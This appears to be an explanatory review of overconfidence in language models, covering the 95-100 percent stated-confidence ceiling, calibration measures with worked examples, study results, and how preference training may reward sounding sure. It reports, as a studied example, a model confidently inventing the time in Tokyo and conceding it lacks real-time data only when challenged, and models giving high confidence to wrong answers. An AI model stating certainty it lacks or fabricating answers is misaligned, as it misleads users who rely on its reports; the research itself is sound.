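# Preference training and the 95 to 100 percent confidence ceiling in language models, and whether prompting can override it

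## What is stated confidence, and when is it too high?

Stated confidence is the number or phrase that a language model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. Researchers usually obtain it by adding an instruction to the question. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, had small models answer trivia questions and then "state your confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100". In a typical failure, a user asks for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model replies that it is 95 percent sure he was an architect, when he was a politician. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the question and the wrong answer from work on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba; the 95 percent is added here for illustration.

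One wrong answer at 95 percent confidence proves little, because a forecaster who says 95 percent should be wrong one time in twenty. The number is too high only if the model is wrong more often than that over many questions. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several current models a chart-reading quiz of 34 questions, each in three variants. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9 percent and got 97.1 percent right. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stated nearly the same average, 97.8 percent, but got 84.3 percent right, so its stated confidence was more than 13 points too high.

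Many models state 95 percent confidence or more on most questions, whether or not their answers are correct. This is called the confidence ceiling, and about nine in ten answers reached it in the seven instruction-tuned models Cacioli studied. A common explanation is that training on human preferences causes this, because people reward answers that sound sure.

### The written number and the token probabilities

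A model's confidence can be read from the number it writes or from the probabilities it gives the tokens in its answer. Tokens are the words or pieces of words in which a language model produces text. At each step, the model's output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the software picks either the most probable token or a random one, weighted by those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the answer's token probability. If the model gives 0.6 to the first half of "politician" and then 0.9 to the second half, the word has a token probability of 0.54.

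The model generates the digits "95" by the same process. Their token probability might be 0.99 or 0.4, and it has no necessary connection with 95 percent. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues from this that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. That explains how the written number can differ from the model's accuracy. The number can still be informative, and for some models it is quite informative, as the figures further down show.

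The token probability of an answer also has problems as a measure of confidence, because it measures how likely the model is to produce a particular string of text, and a correct answer may have several wordings. If a model always gives the same meaning but splits the probability between "politician" and "political leader", each answer can look doubtful. Researchers avoid this problem by sampling several answers and counting how many agree in meaning. They also use this method for commercial models whose owners don't publish token probabilities.

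Repeated sampling also shows the disagreement between the two readings. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes a medical exam question that DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese open model, answered five times. Three answers blamed a misplaced source of the hormone gastrin, one blamed an autoimmune disease, and one was correct. When told to express its uncertainty in words, the model wrote that it was "fairly confident" and gave the autoimmune answer, which was not among the four choices. In surveys, people take "fairly confident" to mean about 76 percent. The paper presents this as a failure case, along with another in which the model hedged over a correct answer that all five samples shared. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

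A third method, called P(True), sits between the two readings. The researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and records the token probability of "True". Some papers, including Wang and Stengel-Eskin's *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), group P(True) with written numbers as "verbalized confidence". But it is still a token probability, and it can behave differently from the written number in the same model. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a DeepSeek model got 90.9 percent of its trivia questions right. Its written confidence closely matched that accuracy, but its P(True) averaged only 77.6 percent.

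### How developers train a model

The human-preference explanation concerns one stage of training, so testing it means comparing models before and after that stage. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), describes how developers generally train a model on massive and diverse data, then adapt it with methods such as supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

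Initial training produces a base model, which learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At each step, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This penalty is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model does best on average by giving each token its true probability. That helps explain why the token probabilities of large base models tend to match how often they are right. Stated confidence is harder to test in base models, because they continue text and may follow a question with more questions. Cacioli dropped a planned hypothesis because the base model, Llama 3 8B, produced no stated confidence. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, likewise left base models out of their test of stated confidence because these models didn't understand the task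 well enough. Many comparisons with base models therefore use token probabilities, and a change in those doesn't necessarily carry over to the number a model writes.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses the same penalty but trains the model on example answers to instructions, written by people or other models. SFT teaches the model to answer a question instead of continuing it. If the examples express confidence in a particular way, the model can learn that too.

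Preference training follows. A judge, usually a person, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and developers collect many thousands of such choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) they first fit a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a score r. They fit it so that

P(judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the language model in small steps towards higher scores. A penalty holds it near its starting point. For each answer the quantity to maximise is, on average,

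r − β · log(p_new / p_SFT),

where p_new and p_SFT are the probabilities that the current model and the SFT model give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

DPO (direct preference optimisation) works without a separate reward model. It takes the pairs of answers directly and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, again measured against the SFT model. The loss on each pair is

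−log σ(β · [log(p_new / p_SFT) for the preferred answer − log(p_new / p_SFT) for the rejected answer]).

Neither objective requires the model's probabilities to match actual frequencies. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about token probabilities, which reinforcement learning encourages a model to concentrate on the most preferred answers. Training on either objective also doesn't test a written "95" against the facts, unless the judges happen to do so.

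Training stages are hard to compare because models released under names ending in "Instruct" or "Chat" have usually gone through both SFT and preference training. If such a model differs from its base model, either stage could be responsible. Separating their effects requires a copy of the model saved after SFT and before preference training. Reasoning models are harder still to compare because their developers often add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

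### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers to which a model gives 80 percent, 80 percent are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in the bin and N is the total. Zero is perfect.

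Discrimination is the degree to which confidence is higher on correct answers than on wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones no better than chance.

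Two imaginary models show how the measures work. Each answers 100 questions and gets 70 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| B | 95% | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| B | 40% | 40 | 13 | 27 |

All of model A's answers fall into one bin, with a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.70. Its ECE is 1 × |0.70 − 0.95| = 0.25. The AUROC compares every correct answer with every wrong one, which makes 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. Both answers in every pair have a confidence of 0.95, and ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.5.

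Model B fills two bins. In the bin at 95 it got 57 of 60 right, which is exactly 95 percent, so the gap there is zero. In the bin at 40 it got 13 of 40 right, or 32.5 percent, a gap of 0.075. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.03. The same 2,100 pairs now divide as follows:

- 57 × 27 = 1,539 pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence
- 57 × 3 + 13 × 27 = 522 ties
- 13 × 3 = 39 pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher confidence

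The AUROC is (1,539 + 522/2) / 2,100 = 1,800 / 2,100, or about 0.86.

With these measures the disagreement between written numbers and token probabilities becomes a quantity, and it can go either way. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, on hard questions with ten choices each. The model got 15.7 percent right. Its ECE was 0.497 by token probability and 0.783 by stated confidence, so the written numbers were much the worse guide. Tian and colleagues had found the reverse in several commercial models of 2023. For GPT-4 on trivia questions they report an ECE of 0.024 for written numbers against 0.078 for answer probabilities estimated from ten samples. (They describe their ECE as using squared gaps, so these values don't belong on the same scale as Gemma's.)

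### Overconfidence and the constant answer

Model A has two faults that need different remedies. It is overconfident, since it states 95 percent confidence but is right 70 percent of the time. It also states the same confidence for every question.

Overconfidence alone is fairly easy to correct. Suppose model B wrote 99 where it now writes 95, and 89 where it now writes 40. Its ECE would be 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.565 = 0.25, the same as model A's, but its AUROC would still be 0.86 because the order of the answers hasn't changed. Anyone with a record of its past answers could make a conversion table, with 99 becoming 95 and 89 becoming 33, and the calibration error would nearly disappear. Zhao and colleagues applied Platt scaling, a standard statistical method for this kind of rescaling, to the stated confidence of Llama-3.2-3B on questions about obscure facts. They fitted it on half of the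 answers, and on the other half the ECE fell from 0.568 to 0.008.

The same treatment makes model A look just as good. Changing every 95 to 70 lowers its ECE to zero, but its AUROC stays at 0.5, and a user who wants to check the doubtful answers by hand still can't tell which ones they are. With model B, the user can accept the 60 answers at 95 percent and check the other 40, which catches 27 of the 30 mistakes. No conversion table can separate model A's answers this way, because a table turns equal inputs into equal outputs and model A gave every answer the same confidence. Cacioli calls this "a validity failure, not a calibration failure".

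A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence is useful. Müller and colleagues warn that when confidence collapses into a narrow range, ECE mostly reflects the model's overall accuracy, and can look excellent if the range happens to be near that accuracy. ECE can also improve while AUROC gets worse. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried a prompting method on OpenAI's o3-mini that improved its average ECE slightly, from 0.101 to 0.087, but its AUROC fell from 0.720 to 0.684. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It is sensitive both to miscalibration and to failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is about 0.27 for model A, 0.21 for model A after rescaling and 0.12 for model B.

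The main problem with the confidence ceiling is that a model states nearly the same confidence for every answer. Real models come close to model A in this respect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions before any retraining. The model answered 57.2 percent of the questions correctly but stated a confidence of 95 percent or more on 97.7 percent of them, and its AUROC was 0.554. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that the P(True) values of Qwen3-8B were similarly concentrated near the top of the scale. Any threshold that kept an acceptable share of the correct answers also let through at least 24 percent of the wrong ones.

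A model could in principle write 100 for its safest answers and 95 for its least certain ones, keeping them in the right order even though every score is high. The share of answers at 95 or above therefore doesn't show how much information the scores carry, and it has to be reported with the AUROC. Some models' stated confidence does help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, the written confidence of a DeepSeek model reached an AUROC of 0.956 and that of Anthropic's Sonnet reached 0.937. The test had only 99 questions, and DeepSeek's accuracy implies just nine wrong answers, so these values are imprecise, but both are far above the 0.5 expected from chance.

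The remaining questions are what causes the ceiling and whether instructions can change it. According to the explanation from human preferences, preference training creates the habit and no later prompt can undo it. These two claims need separate tests, because preference training could create a habit that a well-chosen prompt can still change. A prompt that only gets model A to write 70 instead of 95 would correct its ECE but would not help anyone find the 30 wrong answers.

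## How strong is the ceiling, and which models show it?

### Seven small models and 524 trivia questions

The most direct measurement of the ceiling is a study Cacioli ran in April 2026. Cacioli pre-registered it, publishing the predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data. The study tested seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), small enough to run on a home computer: two Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba, Google's Gemma 2, a model from Mistral, and a Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each model received 524 questions from TriviaQA, a public trivia dataset.

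Cacioli predicted that, averaged over the models, more than 60 percent of answers would have a confidence rating of 95 or more. The average was 91.7 percent, and individual models ranged from 72.4 to 96.8 percent. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave more than 500 answers without a rating below 50. Most models got between 59 and 76 percent of the questions right, so a typical rating was about 20 to 35 points too high.

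The software could not read a confidence level in 18.8 percent of correct answers and 10.1 percent of wrong ones, a difference that could have distorted the result. But when Cacioli counted these answers as being at the ceiling, the average rose only to 92.7 percent.

Cacioli's use of greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, may matter more. If a model gives "95" a probability of 0.6 and "80" a probability of 0.3, greedy decoding will write 95 every time, while random sampling would write 80 in about three answers out of ten. Cacioli acknowledges that the ceiling could therefore look flatter in this study than in products that sample at random.

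The prompt was also minimal. It named a scale from 0 to 100 but didn't explain what a rating of 60 should mean or ask the models to use the whole scale. The study measures what these models do by default, so it can't show whether a better prompt would override the ceiling.

### What the validity screen shows

Before computing any calibration error, Cacioli checked whether the ratings carried enough information to be worth calibrating. The method comes from clinical psychology, where personality questionnaires include checks for people who give the same response throughout. Cacioli divides the ratings into high (50 or more) and low (below 50). A model fails at once if it uses fewer than three different values, or if more than 95 percent of its ratings fall in one group. Models that pass go on to further checks, where a model fails if, for example, at least 95 percent of its wrong answers have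 high ratings or at least half of its correct answers have low ones, provided the sample is large enough to be sure.

All seven models failed the first check. Five gave some low ratings, but even these five rated about 95 to 99 percent of their wrong answers at 50 or higher.

The cut at 50 makes this a coarse test, because ratings that are all above 50 can still separate correct answers from wrong ones. AUROC, which measures this separation, ranged from 0.527 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.683 for Llama 3.1 8B, better than chance in every case.

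A nearly constant confidence rating can still beat chance if the few lower ratings fall on wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, writes 95 on 87 answers and writes a lower number on the other 13. If all 13 are wrong, the AUROC is (70 × 13 + ½ × 70 × 17) / 2,100, or about 0.72, but the other 17 mistakes have the same rating as the correct answers. If the model writes a lower number on only three answers, the AUROC can't exceed 0.55. In six of Cacioli's seven models, between 3 and 13 percent of the answers were rated below the ceiling.

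When Cacioli averaged the ratings across the seven models, questions that were harder for the models received lower confidence, with a correlation of 0.50. A single model gives lower ratings, such as 80, too rarely to help a user much, but the seven together give enough of them to show a pattern.

A second version of the test replaced the percentages with ten labelled classes, running from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ceiling nearly disappeared in most models, but their accuracy on trivia questions also fell sharply. Five models that had scored 59 to 76 percent with the first prompt scored between 0.2 and 4.2 percent with this one. Llama 3.1 8B kept an accuracy of 65.2 percent, but only 31 percent of its responses were readable.

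The wording of the new prompt probably explains much of this. It told the models to classify their confidence in "the answer above" without any reasoning, and as Cacioli quotes it, it didn't ask them to answer the question first. Many of the models may have just followed these instructions. Cacioli blames this prompt and doesn't conclude that categories are unsuitable in general. It's still unknown whether labelled categories would weaken the ceiling in these models.

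### Small models under other prompts

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, an audit of small open models, Karmakar and Chatterjee worded each question in five ways and asked for confidence in a separate message after the answer. They requested a decimal between 0 and 1 in one version of that message and a percentage in the other.

The hardest test was MMLU-Pro, which has exam questions with ten choices each. The five main models got between 16 and 29 percent right, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy. Adding each model's accuracy to this gap gives an average confidence of roughly 83 percent for Llama 3.2 3B, 94 percent for Gemma 3 4B and 98 percent for Mistral 7B. Mistral must have been at the ceiling on most questions. Llama's average could include many lower ratings, so its result is weaker evidence of a ceiling, though the model is still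 very overconfident.

Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal changed the gap by less than 10 points in four of the five models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gap fell from 60 points to 32, but the 32-point figure comes from only one wording of the questions because the others produced too many responses without a readable number. On a test of film reviews, only 0.2 percent of Mistral's responses to one wording contained a readable decimal. Dropping unreadable responses can therefore limit the results to a small and unusual part of a model's output.

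The audit also included easier tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic. On these tasks, the written numbers were sometimes better calibrated than the token probabilities and sometimes worse. This is consistent with a model that writes high numbers regardless of the question, because high numbers are close to its actual accuracy on easy questions.

### Easy questions and the hard-easy effect

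On easy questions some models are actually underconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models stated an average confidence of 88 percent and got 79 percent right, but this average conceals large differences between the sets:

| Model | Question set | Average stated confidence | Right |
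|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Law-school logic puzzles | 85.6% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Law-school logic puzzles | 89.5% | 38.4% |
| GPT-o3 | School reading test | 75.6% | 97.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | School reading test | 67.5% | 88.4% |

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people show this pattern, which they call the hard-easy effect. People are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The effect arises when confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. A model that always stated the same confidence would show the most extreme form of it.

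Question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, to vary difficulty alone. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the true probability for any guess. For guesses within one year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2 percent, but the true probability was 9.6 percent. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5 percent, but the true probability was 92.0 percent.

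Those averages are well below the ceiling and change with difficulty, though how much they change varies greatly between models. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rises with difficulty, where difficulty is 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess is right. The slope is 1 if a model makes good guesses but always states the same confidence, because each point of extra difficulty then adds one point of overconfidence. It is 0 if the stated confidence falls in step with the true probability. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model from Anthropic, and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly responded to difficulty, yet it averaged 79.8 percent, so a model can state nearly constant confidence without being at the ceiling.

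The five models that their developers market as reasoning models had an average slope of 0.17, against 0.73 for the six chat models. Part of this advantage may come from memory, because the life tables are public. Using another language model as a judge, Michael and colleagues found strong signs that DeepSeek-R1 had used specific values from the tables in 71.5 percent of its responses. But they found such signs in only one of 751 responses by Claude Sonnet 3.7, so memorised tables can't explain that model's low slope of 0.18.

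### Frontier models

According to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), early work by Xiong and colleagues in 2023 found that models often stated confidence figures that were too high, but that calibration tended to improve as models became more capable. *ConfidenceBench* tests 15 commercial models on 200 new questions with four choices each. Some require mathematics or spatial reasoning, and others ask for a specific word in a well-known book. A quarter ask about things nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

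Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole confidence scale, and its answers were more often right when its confidence was higher. It was somewhat underconfident on all four types of question. It got 76 percent of the questions right and had a Brier score of 0.103. A model with the same accuracy that gave 95 percent confidence every time would score about 0.22. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

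Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive Google model, did much worse. It got 55 percent right and had a Brier score of 0.367, close to the 0.40 that a constant 95 would produce at that accuracy. Nearly all its ratings were either between 80 and 100 or around 25, which the prompt had explained was the chance of guessing correctly among four choices. Even this model, the worst-calibrated in the test, gave ratings well below the top of the scale for some questions, and it was slightly underconfident on the unanswerable ones.

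Calibration errors become large again on much harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used test of very difficult expert questions. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces results that Scale AI published in February 2026, including each model's accuracy and calibration error. The results don't include average confidence, but a model's average confidence can't exceed the sum of its accuracy and calibration error.

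| Model | Right | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 89% |

If a model gives 91.7 percent of its answers a confidence of 95 percent or more, as in Cacioli's study, its average confidence must be at least 87 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro can't have been that close to the ceiling on this exam, but they were still very overconfident, with calibration errors of nearly 50 points. Gemini's figures are consistent with a nearly constant confidence rating in the nineties.

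Some of the calibration error comes from mistakes in the exam. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30 percent of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, and if it was confident, it also counts as overconfident. *HLE-Verified* (2026) tested models on the exam before and after faulty questions were revised. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40.4 to 48.2 percent, and its calibration error fell by about an eighth, from 56 to 49.

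### One model on several tasks

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the task matters within a single model family. In Sánchez's chart-reading quiz, its stated confidence was close to its accuracy. Sánchez also gave it 41 questions about financial documents, three times each, with only the relevant files available. It rated its confidence in all 123 answers between 90 and 100, but 17 percent were wrong. When Sánchez added irrelevant files to the folder, 118 of its ratings were still 90 or more.

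The ceiling wasn't inevitable on these questions. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had only the relevant files, it rated 97 of its 123 answers at 90 or more, and 95 percent of those were right. Of the 20 it rated between 80 and 89, only 65 percent were right, so a user could have used the lower ratings to decide which answers to check. The test is small, though, and its automatic grader rejected some correct answers over differences such as date format, so GPT-5.6 Sol was probably right somewhat more often than the grader indicated.

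Confidence ratings were far lower on a different task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, before it tried to resolve 87 of them.

| Task | Average stated confidence | Right or solved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | 97.9% | 97.1% |
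| Searching financial documents | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| Resolving open conjectures (Ultra version) | 61.7% | 10.3% |

The model was more than 50 points overconfident on the conjectures, far worse than on the documents, but its estimates were well below the 95 to 100 percent ceiling. They partly separated solved problems from unsolved ones, with an AUROC of 0.714, although this rests on only nine solved problems. The selection of problems probably exaggerated the overconfidence. The model chose the conjectures itself from those where it put its chances at 50 percent or better, which favours problems whose difficulty it underestimated.

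*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared models at telling real portraits from generated ones. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on average, with confidence 0.1 points above its accuracy. Llama 4 Maverick's average confidence was 87.5 percent, but its accuracy was only 58.3 percent. Most of the models tested in June were also nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The leading models of July were up to 12.4 points more confident on correct answers than on wrong ones.

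### Predictions and unfinished work

In the conjecture study, unlike most of the others, the model stated its confidence before it had an answer. An informal multiplication experiment also asked for confidence first, but found underconfidence. Claude Opus 4.5 stated about 15 percent confidence on ten products of 15-digit numbers and then got all ten right. The prompt required a full attempt at every product and a check by a second method. This is a small experiment by one person, but it shows that a current model can state very low confidence and be much too pessimistic. It doesn't show how much confidence the model would have stated after calculating the products.

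Models also can't look up or verify the answers to questions about future events. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked models to predict scientific developments. All were overconfident when they predicted dates or answered yes-or-no questions, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were relatively well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

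Forecasts can be poor and overconfident even when the confidence ratings stay in the middle of the scale, below the ceiling. GPT-4o and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS tended to answer "no" to the yes-or-no questions, and their overall accuracy was about 52 percent. At that accuracy, even a modest confidence rating of 70 would be about 18 points too high.

### How model size and the form of the question matter

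The evidence for a near-universal ceiling comes from small models. Cacioli points out that other researchers found graded confidence in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues compared larger and smaller models of the same generation, and the larger model had the better Brier score in every family, although a larger model also earns a better score by getting more answers right. Size doesn't guarantee an improvement. On the law-school logic puzzles, stated confidence was 89.5 percent for Llama 3.1 70B and 88.8 percent for the 8B version, and both were wrong on more than 60 percent of the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, among the most capable models in any of these tests, had the flattest ratings of the six models on the financial documents.

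The form of the question may matter just as much. Michael and colleagues asked models for a single confidence figure on BoolQ, a set of true-or-false trivia questions. On SciQ, a set of four-choice science questions, they asked for a probability for each choice, with the four adding up to 1. All eleven models were more accurate on SciQ, yet eight of them were more confident on BoolQ. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated 99.4 percent confidence on BoolQ and got 84.9 percent right, while on SciQ it stated 95.4 percent and got 97.6 percent right.

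Difficulty can't explain this, since confidence was higher on the harder set. Having to give the alternatives a probability too may lower the one a model gives its top choice. The two sets also differ in subject, so the comparison is only suggestive. The prompts in *ConfidenceBench* also differed from Cacioli's. They defined 100 as certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess, and gave 75 as an example. These instructions could explain some of the contrast between the full range of ratings from Claude Opus 4.6 and the repeated 95s from the small models, because the two studies used different models, questions and prompts.

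## How could preference training push stated confidence to the top of the scale?

One explanation is that human raters comparing two answers tend to pick the one that sounds sure. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, so confident answers get higher scores. They then train the language model to get high scores, and as a result it gives a high number when a user asks how confident it is.

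*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) makes the strongest version of this case, arguing that confident fabrication is a structural consequence of RLHF. In one example, a user asks a commercial model for the time in Tokyo and is told 3:47 PM. The model responds that it has no access to real-time data only after the user questions the answer. DeVilling argues that raters penalise admissions of uncertainty, so training favours an invented time over "I don't know". The argument is philosophical and the paper presents no data, so the evidence for each step has to come from elsewhere.

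### Do raters dislike hedging?

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a preference for confident wording in four public datasets of paired answers, including sets from OpenAI and Anthropic. They counted hedges, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and emphatic phrases, such as "I'm 100% certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02 percent of the rejected texts and 4.47 percent of the preferred ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9 percent less often than plain ones.

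Raters therefore mildly disliked hedging, but they didn't prefer emphasis. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95 percent against 2.72 percent in chosen texts, and raters chose plain texts over emphatic ones. The comparisons don't hold the content fixed, so some hedged texts may have lost because they were worse answers.

A plain answer sounds confident to most people. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply. They were willing to rely on the reply nearly 90 percent of the time when it began plainly, and about as often when it began emphatically. When it began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90 percent of the time.

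More recent experiments control the content better. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated their satisfaction with 18 replies on a five-point scale. Some replies were correct, some were wrong, and in most conditions a few were refusals. Answers scored about 1.9 points higher than refusals, but correct answers scored only about 0.75 points higher than wrong ones. Participants rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones but still found them more satisfying than refusals. When refusals were rare, adding a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but they remained the least satisfying replies.

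A reward model that reproduced these ratings would score a wrong answer above a refusal. But people would probably mark down a modestly confident answer, such as "Port Vila, 60 percent", less than the experiment suggests, because unlike a refusal, it still gives them an answer.

Hedges also make people less willing to accept a statement. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added hedges to all of the AI's wrong statements and none of its correct ones. Acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59 to 34 percent, and acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed. In another condition, the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, and 13 of the 42 hedges fell on correct statements. Acceptance of correct statements then fell by 18 points, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

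Raters may rely on tone because they lack the time or knowledge to check the facts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may go by superficial features, and that when unsure raters are forced to choose, their choice may not reflect a preference. If two answers name different capitals for a country and the rater doesn't know which is right, tone is one of the few differences left to judge.

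### How choices become a reward

Developers fit the reward model by minimising a preference loss. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the standard form, which for each pair of answers is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. If both answers have the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer is 2 points ahead and rises to 2.13 if it is 2 points behind. The loss depends on which answer the rater picked and not on whether that answer was correct.

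Suppose many pairs differ only in tone, and raters pick the assured version 73 percent of the time. The average loss is lowest when σ(gap) = 0.73, which happens when the assured version scores 1 point higher. In general, if raters pick it with probability q, the best gap is log(q / (1 − q)). A 62 percent preference gives a gap of 0.5, and an even split gives zero.

Actual reward models can have much larger gaps. Zhou and colleagues tested one from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, that was trained on the same four datasets. They gave it questions about capitals, each paired with a reply that contained only an opening phrase and no answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings corresponds to raters choosing the plain one 99.7 percent of the time, a far stronger preference than the raters had shown.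 The gap may be smaller for complete replies.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the same reward model and four newer ones on complete answers, comparing "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". A good reward model should prefer the direct version of a correct answer and the hedged version of a wrong one. All five favoured the direct version of wrong answers too. The models' accuracy at scoring a correct answer above a wrong one fell by 22.6 percent on average when the correct answer contained the hedge.

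Much of this penalty corresponded to a single direction in each reward model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. When Fein and colleagues removed that direction, the penalty shrank in all five models, but their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1 percent. The penalty therefore wasn't necessary for judging the quality of answers.

### How the reward changes the model's probabilities

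The best possible trade-off between a high reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a simple form. For each possible answer y,

p_new(y) = p_start(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The formula follows from rewriting the training objective. Call the distribution on the right p\*. The average reward minus the penalty equals

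β · log Z − β · KL(p_new, p\*),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The first term doesn't depend on p_new, so the objective is highest when p_new equals p\*.

DPO aims at the same solution. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β · log(p_new / p_start) + β · log Z. Substituting this into the preference loss gives the DPO loss, with the Z terms canceling because both answers have the same prompt. Leaving out the separate reward model therefore doesn't remove the incentive to sound sure.

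Here is an imaginary example with three confidence levels and β = 0.25. The bonus is the extra reward for writing each number.

| Stated confidence | Starting probability | Bonus | exp(bonus / β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| 80 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 7.39 | 2.96 | 0.15 |
| 95 | 0.3 | 1 | 54.60 | 16.38 | 0.83 |

The products add to 19.64, and dividing each by this total gives the new probabilities. The average stated confidence rises from 78.5 to 92.2. With greedy decoding the change looks larger, because the starting model always writes 80 and the new one always writes 95.

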